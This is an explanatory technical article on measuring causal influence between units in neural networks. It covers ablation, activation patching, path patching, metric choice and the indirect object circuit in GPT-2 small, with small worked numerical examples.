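# Estimating how strongly one unit causally influences another in large neural networks

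## What it means for one unit to influence another

Estimating causal influence in a neural network means measuring how much one part of the network changes another part or the network's output. It is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good enough, but it doesn't produce a description of what each part does. Suppose a language model refuses a request. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) ask whether an internal concept of toxicity caused the refusal, or only a superficial correlate such as the mention of a demographic group. The network may well contain both kinds of information, so answering the question requires estimating how much each one influenced the refusal.

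### Units, layers and gradients

A unit is any part of a network whose value a researcher can read and change. It may be a neuron (one number in a layer's output), an attention head, a whole layer, or a learned feature, which is a direction that combines many neurons. A unit's activation is the value it takes on a given input. A forward pass starts from the input and computes each layer's activations from those of earlier layers until it reaches the output, so within one pass a unit can influence only units computed after it.

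Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. From there it keeps one running list of numbers per token position, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as simply the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each block of the network has an attention layer, whose heads move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position by itself. Both compute their output from the stream and add it back:

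stream after block *l* = stream after block *l* − 1 + attention output + MLP output

A last matrix, the unembedding, turns the final state of the stream into logits, one raw score for each possible next token.

Because each layer adds its output to a shared stream, a unit in layer 3 can influence a unit in layer 20 directly, as well as through the layers between. Elhage and colleagues multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of another to get the "virtual weights" that connect them, however far apart the layers are. There are therefore many more connections than those between adjacent layers, and they all share the stream's limited number of dimensions. By their count, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one.

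Training relies on another computation, the backward pass. It starts from a number at the end of the network and works back through the layers, using the chain rule to find that number's gradient with respect to every activation and weight. A gradient is a slope, so if the gradient of the output with respect to some unit is 4, raising the unit by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.04. One backward pass gives the gradients for all units, so computing them takes little compute, but they are only reliable for small changes.

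### Influence as the result of an intervention

An intervention sets a unit to a chosen value during a run and lets everything after it recompute. The influence of unit A on unit B, for an input *x*, is the change in B that follows:

influence of A on B = B(*x* | do(A = *a*′)) − B(*x*)

Here *a*′ is the new value of A, and B(*x*) is the value B takes without intervention. The do-operator, which comes from computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, distinguishes forcing A to a value from waiting for an input on which A happens to have that value. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) define the operation as replacing the function that computes A with a constant and leaving every other function in the network unchanged. A then no longer depends on anything before it, and everything after A runs as usual on the new value.

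Geiger and colleagues also give a yes-or-no criterion. A is a direct cause of B if, for some setting of all the other units, two different values of A produce two different values of B. This is probably true of most connected pairs in a densely connected network, so a "yes" carries little information. Researchers want to know how strongly A influences B.

In one respect, cause and effect are easy to study in a neural network. The structure of the computation is itself the causal graph, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect*, and researchers know it with certainty down to the individual parameter. They can also rerun the network on the same input as often as they like, whereas a doctor cannot repeat a treatment on a patient under identical conditions.

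### Total, direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave the definitions that most later work on networks borrows. A network with two units and one output is enough to show them:

B = ReLU(A − 1)

*y* = 3B + A

ReLU is a common function in neural networks that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Experiments usually compare two matched inputs that differ in the detail under study, a clean input and a corrupted one. Let A be 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. On the clean input B is then 1 and *y* is 5. Now run the clean input again and set A to 0:

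| Run on the clean input | A | B | *y* | Change in *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2 | 1 | 5 | |
| A set to 0, B recomputes | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 (total) |
| A set to 0, B held at 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | −2 (direct) |
| A held at 2, B set to 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −3 (indirect, through B) |

The influence of A on B is −1. The total effect of A on *y* is the whole change, −5. For the direct effect, A moves while B keeps the value it had, which leaves only the plain "+ A" term to act. For the indirect effect A stays put and B takes the value it would have had if A had moved. Writing *a* and *b* for the clean values and *b*′ for the value of B once A is *a*′:

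total effect = *y*(*x* | do(A = *a*′)) − *y*(*x*)

direct effect = *y*(*x* | do(A = *a*′, B = *b*)) − *y*(*x*)

indirect effect = *y*(*x* | do(A = *a*, B = *b*′)) − *y*(*x*)

The slope of *y* at the clean input is 4. Extrapolating from that slope would have given a total of −8, because doing so ignores the flat part of ReLU below A = 1.

In a real transformer, the direct effect of a layer on a logit is nearly as easy to compute. McGrath and colleagues take the change in the layer's output, divide it by the network's final normalisation factor (frozen at its original value), and multiply by the unembedding. Only units at the same token position as the prediction can have a direct effect, because the influence of units at earlier positions has to pass through at least one attention head first.

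In the worked example, the two parts, −2 and −3, add up to the total of −5 because *y* is a sum of one term in A and one in B. Pearl showed that the parts add up in linear models but need not in others. If the output is instead *y* = A × B, it equals 2 on the clean input. Setting A to 0 then has total, direct and indirect effects of −2 each, because setting either A or B to 0 is enough to make the product 0. The parts sum to −4, which is larger in size than the total. In Pearl's own example, they sum to less than the total. A patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only together with aspirin. The direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing when aspirin is held at its untreated level of zero. If aspirin also does nothing by itself, the indirect effect is zero too, even though the treatment works.

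In general, the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the *reverse* change. In the product example, if we start from A = 0 and B = 0 and move only B back to 1, the output stays at 0, and −2 − 0 gives the correct −2. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) defines the indirect effect in this way, so that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. But an effect that A and B produce only jointly still has to be counted as either direct or indirect. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, find such joint effects inside the standard measurements on GPT-2, a small language model, where they hide some components and inflate others.

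Papers also use different names for these effects. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig et al., 2020) applies Pearl's effects to neurons and attention heads, treating a change in the *input* as the cause and the unit as an intermediate step. A unit's "indirect effect" is the part of the input's effect that passes through it. McGrath and colleagues treat the unit itself as the cause and call the result of changing it a total effect. When the replacement value comes from the other input, both names describe the same experiment. Mueller and colleagues also use "indirect effect" but subtract in the opposite order, so A's −5 would be +5 in their convention. The figures above treat the unit as the cause, which fits the question of what one unit does to another.

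### Why correlation is not enough

Activations are easier to read than to change, but a correlation between two units' activations doesn't show that one influences the other. Suppose an earlier unit C feeds both A and B, and A has no connection to B. A and B track each other closely across thousands of inputs, yet setting A to any value leaves B unchanged. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that a correlation is equally consistent with A causing B and with something else causing both. In its running example, the activations at some layer may predict refusals accurately while an earlier layer holds a different concept that drives both the activations and the refusals. Correlation can also miss real influence. In the worked example, on a set of inputs where A never exceeds 1, B stays at 0 and so correlates with nothing,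 but setting A to 2 changes it.

Experiments also show that the neurons in an image classifier that respond strongly to one class of picture are not necessarily the ones that matter most. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, review ablation experiments, which remove a unit's information and measure the damage. Early experiments suggested that selective units were no more important than unselective ones. Later experiments that removed many units together found selectivity mildly beneficial, so there is a weak relation between selectivity and importance. *CRANE* (2026) describes a similar problem in multilingual language models, where interfering with the neurons that activate mostly for one language need not harm the model's performance in that language specifically.

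Joshi and colleagues sort evidence using Pearl's ladder, which runs from associations, through the effects of interventions, to counterfactuals about a single case. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. That figure depends on how they coded verbs (they count "encodes" as a possible counterfactual claim), so it measures loose wording more than wrong results. They also hold that counterfactual claims about a single prompt are largely unverifiable. This seems too strong when a claim specifies the unit, its replacement value and the input, because running the network again shows whether the claim is true. The concern is fair for broader claims, such as that a unit is *the* mechanism behind a behaviour, or that it will act the same way on untried prompts.

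### Influence on a unit and influence on the output

Most published methods measure a unit's effect on the output. This differs from its effect on another unit, and neither can be calculated from the other. In the worked example, A changes B by −1 and *y* by −5. McGrath and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a later unit computes exactly −A and the output is the sum of A and that unit. A then completely controls the later unit but has a total effect of zero on the output. They found a partial version of this in a language model with 7 billion parameters. Its late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely next token, and lower it less once an ablation removes the attention layer that was raising it.

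To see such effects, they ablated one layer and then recomputed how much each later layer contributed to that token's score. This comes closer to measuring influence between units, but it still measures only contributions to the output. If a later layer changed in a way that only other layers use, its direct contribution to the score could stay the same, and the method would miss the change. Measuring the change in the later unit itself avoids this problem. But when that unit is a head or a layer, the change is a list of numbers, and the researcher has to choose how to reduce the list to a single number.

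### What every estimate depends on

The size of a unit's influence depends on how it is measured. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision network, lists the choices that papers often leave implicit: the replacement value, the metric (the single number used to measure the effect) and the reference distribution (the inputs used for comparison). *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats earlier advice to read such results as evidence of a causal contribution under a specified setup. The small example shows why.

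The measured effect of A on *y* depends on the value that replaces A's original value. Setting A to 0 changes *y* by −5, but setting it to 1 already changes *y* by −4, so the first half of the change in A produces four fifths of the effect. Testing only one of these values would not show this.

The set of inputs matters as much. On an input where A is 1, B is already 0, and setting A to 0 leaves B unchanged and changes *y* by only −1. Over a data set split equally between such inputs and clean ones, the average effect on *y* is −3, although no single input has that effect. When the experiment uses matched pairs, the meaning of the measured effect depends even more on the corrupted input. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, observes that the corrupted prompt essentially defines the task. Its experiments swap either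 the symbol of the correct answer or its content, and the two swaps test different things.

How much of A's effect is direct also depends on the metric. Suppose *y* is a score that the standard logistic function converts into a probability. Setting A to 0 lowers the probability from 0.99 in the clean run to 0.50, a total effect of −0.49. The direct effect is now −0.04 and the indirect effect −0.11, and they no longer add up to the total. The direct route accounts for about 8% of A's effect on the probability, compared with 40% of its effect on the score, even though the network and the interventions are the same.

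## Measuring influence by changing a unit: ablation and activation patching

Ablation and activation patching are the two standard ways to measure influence by direct intervention. Both replace a unit's value, but they differ in the replacement. Ablation uses a value that carries no information about the current input, so it measures how much the network loses without that information. Activation patching uses the value the unit takes on a matched input, so it measures how much of the difference between the two inputs passes through the unit.

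### Ablating with a constant or a random value

The choice of replacement value matters even in the two-unit network from the worked example, where B = ReLU(A − 1) and *y* = 3B + A. Suppose A is 2 on half the inputs and 0 on the other half, so that *y* is 5 or 0. The last column gives the mean squared difference between the original and ablated outputs over the data set.

| Ablation | A becomes | *y* becomes | Average squared error |
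|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Resample | 0 or 2, at random | 0 or 5 | 12.5 |
| Optimal | 1.375 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

Zero ablation measures how the network performs when a unit's activation is set to zero. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that an activation of zero has no special meaning. For example, a neuron whose activation always lies between 9 and 11 carries little information, but training has fitted the later layers to a value of about 10, so changing it to 0 may greatly harm performance. Zero ablation would then rank the neuron as important because it supplies a constant.

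Mean ablation sets a unit to its average, which removes only the variation around that average, so it measures how much the variation matters. But the average may be a value that the unit never takes, as in the table, where A is never 1. An average over a narrow set of prompts also retains whatever those prompts have in common, so mean ablation can't show that the unit supplies this shared information.

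Resample ablation replaces the unit's value with its value on another input, drawn at random. The unit does take such values, but they carry information about the wrong input. In the example, half of the draws leave the output unchanged and the other half give an error of 25.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two kinds of damage deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of what the unit carried about the input. Spoofing is the effect of the false information that comes in with the replacement. It may lead the network to treat the input as a different one, or it may contradict what the other units carry, and later activations then become incoherent. Only deletion measures the importance of the unit, so they look for the constant that does the least damage:

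*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average loss between *y*(*x* | do(A = *a*)) and *y*(*x*)

In practice they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They prove that no other replacement drawn independently of the input does less damage than *a*\*. The expected loss of any such replacement is an average over the losses of constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. Since *a*\* already removes all information about the input, any extra damage from another method of this kind must come from spoofing.

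Li and Janson compared the methods on indirect object identification, a common task in this field. Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", GPT-2 small answers "John". For the median attention head or MLP, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of what the older methods measured on this task was therefore spoofing. The methods also ranked the components differently. The benchmark was to replace a component's output with its output on a matched prompt with different names. The rank correlation with this benchmark was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

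The value that does the least damage can still be unrealistic, though. In the small example the optimal value is 1.375, which A never takes either. Optimal ablation also measures how well the rest of the network could do without the unit, which is different from the effect of a specific change to the unit. Moving A from 2 to 0 still changes *y* by −5.

### Activation patching between matched inputs

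Activation patching needs two prompts and three runs. Suppose the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted one is "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the clean prompt and saves the activations, runs the corrupted prompt and records the output, and then runs the corrupted prompt again with one unit set to its saved clean value. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the unit carries something that distinguishes the two landmarks. A common metric is the logit difference, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, scale it so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

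effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Researchers usually repeat this for every layer and token position, or for every attention head, to map where the difference is located.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines which units activation patching finds. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that if the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates units that process the landmark, whereas activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locate units that store the language of the prompt. The method can't detect units that do the same thing on both prompts. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds units that distinguish the two people, but misses units that respond to political leaders in general or indicate that the answer should be a country.

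The choice of which names to change also affects results on real circuits. Wang and colleagues (2022) had found three "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. Zhang and Nanda missed most of these heads when they changed only the second mention of the repeated name, but almost every variant of the method found all three when they changed both names at their first mention.

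### Whether a unit is needed and whether it is enough

Patching can go in either direction. A researcher can corrupt one unit in an otherwise clean run, which tests whether the unit is needed for the behaviour. Or the researcher can restore one unit in an otherwise corrupted run, which tests whether the unit is enough to bring the behaviour back. Heimersheim and Nanda, who call the two directions noising and denoising, stress that they are not mirror images, and they show this with logic gates. Let A and B both be 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and let C be the output:

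| Gate | C, clean run | C after corrupting A in the clean run | C, corrupted run | C after restoring A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C = A OR B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The AND gate needs A, but restoring A alone doesn't turn the gate back on, because B is still corrupted. A is enough to turn on the OR gate, but removing A has no effect, because B keeps the gate on. A researcher who only restores units, or only removes them, will therefore miss both inputs of one type of gate. In transformers, an attention head that depends on an earlier head behaves like an AND gate, and backup heads that take over when another head fails behave like an OR gate (self-repair, discussed below).

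In the AND gate, restoring A leaves the output unchanged even though A carries half of the relevant information. People usually overlook this when they interpret patching results. For example, *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, describes an unchanged output as evidence that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

Restoring a unit can also hide its dependence on other units. In an invented example by Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, because the neuron's clean value already includes the head's contribution. Restoring the head alone has no effect. Corrupting units one at a time identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, but finding out which of them feeds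 which requires intervening on single connections (path patching).

### Corrupting the input with noise

Matched prompts can be hard to write because they should have the same number of tokens and differ only in the detail under study. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues (2022) introduced to find where language models store facts, avoids this problem by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, such as those of "Eiffel Tower". The researcher then restores units in the noisy run to their clean values, one at a time, to find which are enough to recover the answer. The result is sensitive to the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can give the correct answer despite the noise.

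Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token replacement, which swaps the original name for a similar one. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts and GPT-2 XL, which answered 49.0% of them correctly. They restored the MLPs at the last token of the subject, five adjacent layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, consistent with Meng and colleagues' claim that early-middle MLPs recall facts. With token replacement, that peak was hardly visible. Across different numbers of restored layers, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as token replacement did. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, token replacement gave the more concentrated result.

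Further measurements on GPT-2 small suggest why the methods disagree. On 500 clean prompts of the indirect object task, the name mover heads gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. Token replacement swapped the roles of the two names but preserved this pattern. With noise, the heads split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. When Zhang and Nanda restored a group of earlier heads that steer the name movers, the logit difference recovered completely after token replacement (1.04 on the scale above), but only about halfway after noise (0.49). Noise also made a head in the first layer appear to harm the task, although the earlier analysis had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it fits the explanation that noise both removes the information and disrupts the mechanism under study. They recommend token replacement wherever suitable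 prompts exist.

They also checked the practice of restoring several layers together. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the highest effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the summed effects of restoring each layer separately. A peak from such an experiment therefore reflects the whole window and doesn't show that the middle layer is important. All of these experiments restore clean activations in a corrupted run, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

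### Choosing the metric

The same patches can make different units look important depending on the metric. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of the MLPs at the last token of the subject and divided that by the sum at the subject's middle tokens. With token replacement, the ratio was 4.33 when they measured the probability of the correct answer and 1.22 when they measured the logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the total effect was larger at the last token when measured by probability, but larger at the middle tokens when measured by logit difference.

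Probability also cannot fall below zero, so as a metric it can miss heads that lower the score of the correct name. GPT-2 small has two such heads. In the corrupted run, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which for a harmful head meant about −0.027 or lower. One of the two heads had an effect of −0.022 and was missed, whereas the logit difference detected both. With a stronger corruption that replaced all the names, the correct name's probability fell to 0.0005, and the probability metric missed both heads.

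Probabilities are a nonlinear function of logits, so a unit that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other units have already contributed, as Heimersheim and Nanda note. Accuracy is even worse for measuring partial effects, because it changes only when a unit pushes the answer over a threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which is roughly linear in the residual stream and is unaffected by units that raise both answers' logits equally. But the logit difference can also mislead, because the corrupted model usually gives the incorrect answer the higher logit. A patch that merely damages the model will lower that logit and look like a partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately reveals this.

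They advise computing several metrics, since each takes little extra computation once the run is done, and trusting the logit difference most when the metrics disagree. To measure one unit's influence on another, a researcher can use a metric from inside the network, such as the activation of a key neuron or one head's attention to a name.

### Substituted values that the network never produces

Patching from a real input can still produce unrealistic activations unless the researcher replaces everything at once. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric argument for this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations of two neurons always fall within a circle of radius 1. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). If a researcher copies the first neuron's value from one input and keeps the second neuron's value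 from the other, the result is (1, 1), which is outside the circle at 1.41 from the centre. Each value is normal by itself, but the network never produces the combination. They prove that, with enough patches, this happens for nearly any shape, the exception being a box aligned with the axes. They also measured three common methods on language models. In all three, the altered activations differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differ from each other.

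Some of these differences are harmless. For example, if later layers multiply the unusual part of an activation by zero, it doesn't affect the output. But an unusual value can also trigger a computation that the network never performs on real inputs. The researcher may then see exactly the predicted change in output and attribute it to the wrong mechanism. This matters if the researcher wants to explain how the network normally works, but not if they only want to control the output.

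### Patching a direction and waking a dormant pathway

This problem is at the centre of a dispute about patching single directions. Networks often spread a feature over many neurons, so researchers may replace only the part of a layer's activation that lies along one direction. If **v** is a unit vector, **h** the activation in the current run and **h**′ the activation on the other input, the patched activation is

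**h** + (**v** · **h**′ − **v** · **h**) **v**

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds **v** by gradient descent, looking for the direction whose patch changes the output as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a direction can pass this test even though the network doesn't use it. Their smallest example has three hidden units:

**h** = (*x*, 0, *x*)

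*y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

The network copies its input to its output through *h*₃. *h*₁ varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and *h*₂ is connected to the output but is 0 on every input. On *x* = 1, **h** is (1, 0, 1). If we patch along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂ with values from *x*′ = 5, the activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching *h*₃ would have given the same output, but this patch left *h*₃ unchanged. The variation in *h*₁ set the size of the patch, and the patch changed the output through *h*₂, which is normally dormant.

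They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They trained a direction in the layer 8 MLP to carry the order of the two names, and tested it on sentences with new names and wording. Patching this direction reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7%, but only by 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that has no connection to the output. Patching the whole MLP increased the logit difference by 8%. For a direction in the residual stream, the patch reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, or by 127.5% with the disconnected part removed, and patching the whole residual stream reduced it by 123.6%. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the other name on average.

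Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that even *h*₃, the direction the small network uses, loses most of its effect when they remove the part with no connection to the output, giving 1.8 instead of 5. They get 1.8 because they leave the rest of the direction at its shortened length. If we rescale it to unit length, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction then also gives 5, because with a single output, removing the unconnected part leaves both directions on the same line. So Wu and colleagues are right that this test can't identify the misleading direction in the small example, with or without rescaling.

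They also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a null result. The logit difference can fall by a large percentage even when the probabilities barely change. If the patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had defended this percentage metric by arguing that several units usually contribute to an answer, so a unit that shifts it halfway is important even if it can't flip the answer alone. The average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, so the 0.505 example doesn't describe their data well.

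When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got nearly the same numbers, so the dispute is mainly about interpretation. The whole-layer patch seems the most informative result. If the MLP passed on the order of the names in normal operation, replacing all its activations should have had some effect in the intended direction. Makelov and colleagues concede that the layer might contain two real signals that cancel each other, but they find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating units would have such a pair. Either interpretation supports comparing a patch along a direction with a patch of the whole unit when estimating influence.

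Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built a test in which the true mechanism is known. They added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stay inactive on every test prompt but can fire when an intervention produces unusual activations. Switching them off shows whether a successful patch depended on them. On a task about pronouns and gender, when the added pathways pushed individual neurons out of their normal range, 81–100% of DAS's successes came mainly through those pathways. The distance between the patched activation and its nearest natural neighbour did not help identify these cases, and on this task it did worse than chance.

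A better check was to limit later neurons to the values they take in natural runs with the same output, and see how much of the effect disappeared. This worked well when a pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual. Without any added pathways, at most 0.8% of successful patches in GPT-2 and the Pythia models depended on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B the share reached about 30% on a grammar task, but only for a version of DAS that Liu and Chen had prevented from using the genuine direction. Optimised directions use such pathways where they exist, but it is still uncertain how common the pathways are in ordinary models, since the check can miss some of them.

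### Patching weights instead of activations

An activation patch locates where information is present during a run, but the patched unit may only be passing on what earlier units computed, like the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) intervenes on the weights instead. They take a base model and a version of it trained further to follow instructions, keep the input fixed, and copy the weights of one attention head or neuron from the instruction-trained version into the base model. They copy a neuron's input and output weights, but only a head's query and output weights, because several heads may share the key and value weights.

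Their metric is internal. They run the trained model on prompts with and without an instruction and average the difference in the residual stream, which gives a direction associated with following instructions. The score *F* is the similarity between a model's activation and this direction. The effect of a unit is the share of the gap between the two models that its weights close, averaged over inputs:

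effect = (*F* of base model with the unit's new weights − *F* of base model) / (*F* of trained model − *F* of base model)

To screen all neurons, Sun and colleagues replaced the exact swap with a gradient approximation, because testing each neuron separately would have taken too many runs. The highest-scoring candidates for the source of the behaviour were in early layers. Patching activations instead pointed to attention heads in the middle layers, which appear to collect the signal and route it onwards, and to later units that turn it into text. Using the scores to decide how to merge specialised models also gave the best average performance among the methods compared, which is some independent support for the scores.

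The method can only find what differs between the two models. If further training left a unit's weights unchanged, its measured effect is zero, even if the behaviour would break down without it. And because the method restores one unit at a time in the base model, two units that work only together, as in the AND gate, will both appear to do nothing, as in any restoration experiment.

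## Measuring influence along a single connection: path patching

Path patching measures what one unit, the sender, passes to another, the receiver. Ablation and activation patching change the sender's activation for all later units, so they can show that a unit matters but not which later units use its activation. Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to work out how GPT-2 small completes the indirect object task.

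### The procedure

Path patching keeps the sender's direct influence on the receiver and blocks the indirect routes through units in between:

1. Run the network on the clean input and on the corrupted input, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the clean input again with the sender set to its corrupted value.
3. In that same run, hold the units between the sender and the receiver at their clean values.
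4. Record the value that the receiver now takes.
5. Start a fresh clean run, set only the receiver to the recorded value, let everything after it recompute, and measure the change in the metric.

The change in the receiver at step 4 measures one unit's influence on the other along this connection. The change at step 5 measures how much the output depends on this connection.

In the worked example (B = ReLU(A − 1) and *y* = 3B + A, with A at 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one), patching the connection from A to B changes B by −1 at step 4 and *y* by −3 at step 5. The change in *y* is the indirect effect from before. For the connection from A to *y*, the receiver is the output, and the result is the direct effect, −2.

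This network has nothing between A and B to hold fixed, so step 3 does no work. Suppose we add a unit C that copies A, and let B read both:

C = A

B = ReLU(A + C − 1)

On the clean input, C is 2, B is 3 and *y* is 11.

| Intervention | A as read by B | C as read by B | B | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 3 | |
| Corrupt A, let C recompute | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Corrupt only A → B | 0 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
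| Corrupt only A → C → B | 2 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Without step 3, we would attribute a change of −3 to the direct connection, when its own effect is −2. The effects of the two routes add up to −4 rather than −3 because B can't fall below zero, so path effects need not sum to the total effect either.

What counts as a direct connection depends on which units the researcher holds fixed. Wang and colleagues hold the other attention heads fixed but let the MLPs recompute, so a "direct" effect of one head on another in their results includes any influence that passes through an MLP between them.

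### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

Path patching can target an attention head's query, key and value inputs separately. The match between the query and each position's key determines how much the head attends to that position, and the values are what the head copies from the positions it attends to.

The clean inputs were sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". For the corrupted input, Wang and colleagues kept the sentence structure but used three unrelated names, so no name was the obvious answer. Their metric was the average logit difference, which is 3.56 in the unmodified model.

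They worked backwards from the output, first patching the connection from each head to the logits. This identified the three name movers, which are in layers 9 and 10 and copy whatever name they attend to, and the two heads that lower the correct name's score.

Wang and colleagues next looked for what makes the name movers attend to "John" rather than "Mary". They patched the connection from each earlier head to the name movers' queries, and the logit difference dropped clearly for four heads in layers 7 and 8. When they patched all four connections at once, the name movers paid more attention to the first "Mary" and less to "John". They called the four heads S-inhibition heads because they inhibit attention to the subject of the sentence.

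Wang and colleagues plot the drop for each of these connections on a heat map. The numbers in their text come from patching the heads' whole outputs, which changes what the heads send along every connection. When they replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from a sentence with the first two names swapped, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name on average. When they kept the positions but used random names, it fell only to 2.45. The heads therefore mostly transmit where the repeated name first occurred and, to a lesser extent, which name it is.

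Repeating the procedure on the inputs of the S-inhibition heads, and then on the inputs of the heads found there, gave the rest of the circuit:

| Type of head | Number | What the heads do | Where they send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about a name to the next position | Keys of induction heads |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Signal that a name has occurred before, and where | Values or keys of S-inhibition heads |
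| Induction | 4 | Give the same signal, using the previous token heads | Values or keys of S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer attention away from the repeated name | Queries of name movers |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name | Logits |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to | Logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy names mainly once the name movers are gone | Logits |

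To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the attention outputs outside these 26 heads with averages. The logit difference was then within 0.46 of the full model's, so they credit the circuit with 87% of the model's performance. But the circuit isn't complete, because they searched for sets of heads whose removal affects it and the full model differently, and found some that left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two. They also left all MLPs in place, and the model cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. Researchers still use the task as a test bed, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), partly because they can compare new findings with this circuit.

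### Testing a hypothesis about a set of paths

A circuit like this one implies that some paths through the network matter and the rest do not. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, turned path patching into a test of such claims. The researcher lists the important paths from input to output. The method then gives each path its own copy of the input, duplicating any unit that several paths share. The copies on important paths receive the clean input, and all others receive the corrupted input. If the hypothesis is correct, the output should not change. The score compares the remaining change with the change from a baseline in which none of the paths under study matter:

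share explained = 1 − (average change with only the unimportant paths corrupted) / (average change in the baseline)

In the original two-unit example, with A as the input, one path to *y* goes through B and the other is direct. Under the hypothesis that only the path through B matters, B receives 2 while the direct path carries 0, so *y* is 3 instead of 5. Corrupting both paths would lower *y* by 5, so the hypothesis leaves 2 of that 5 unexplained and scores 60%. The hypothesis that only the direct path matters scores 40%.

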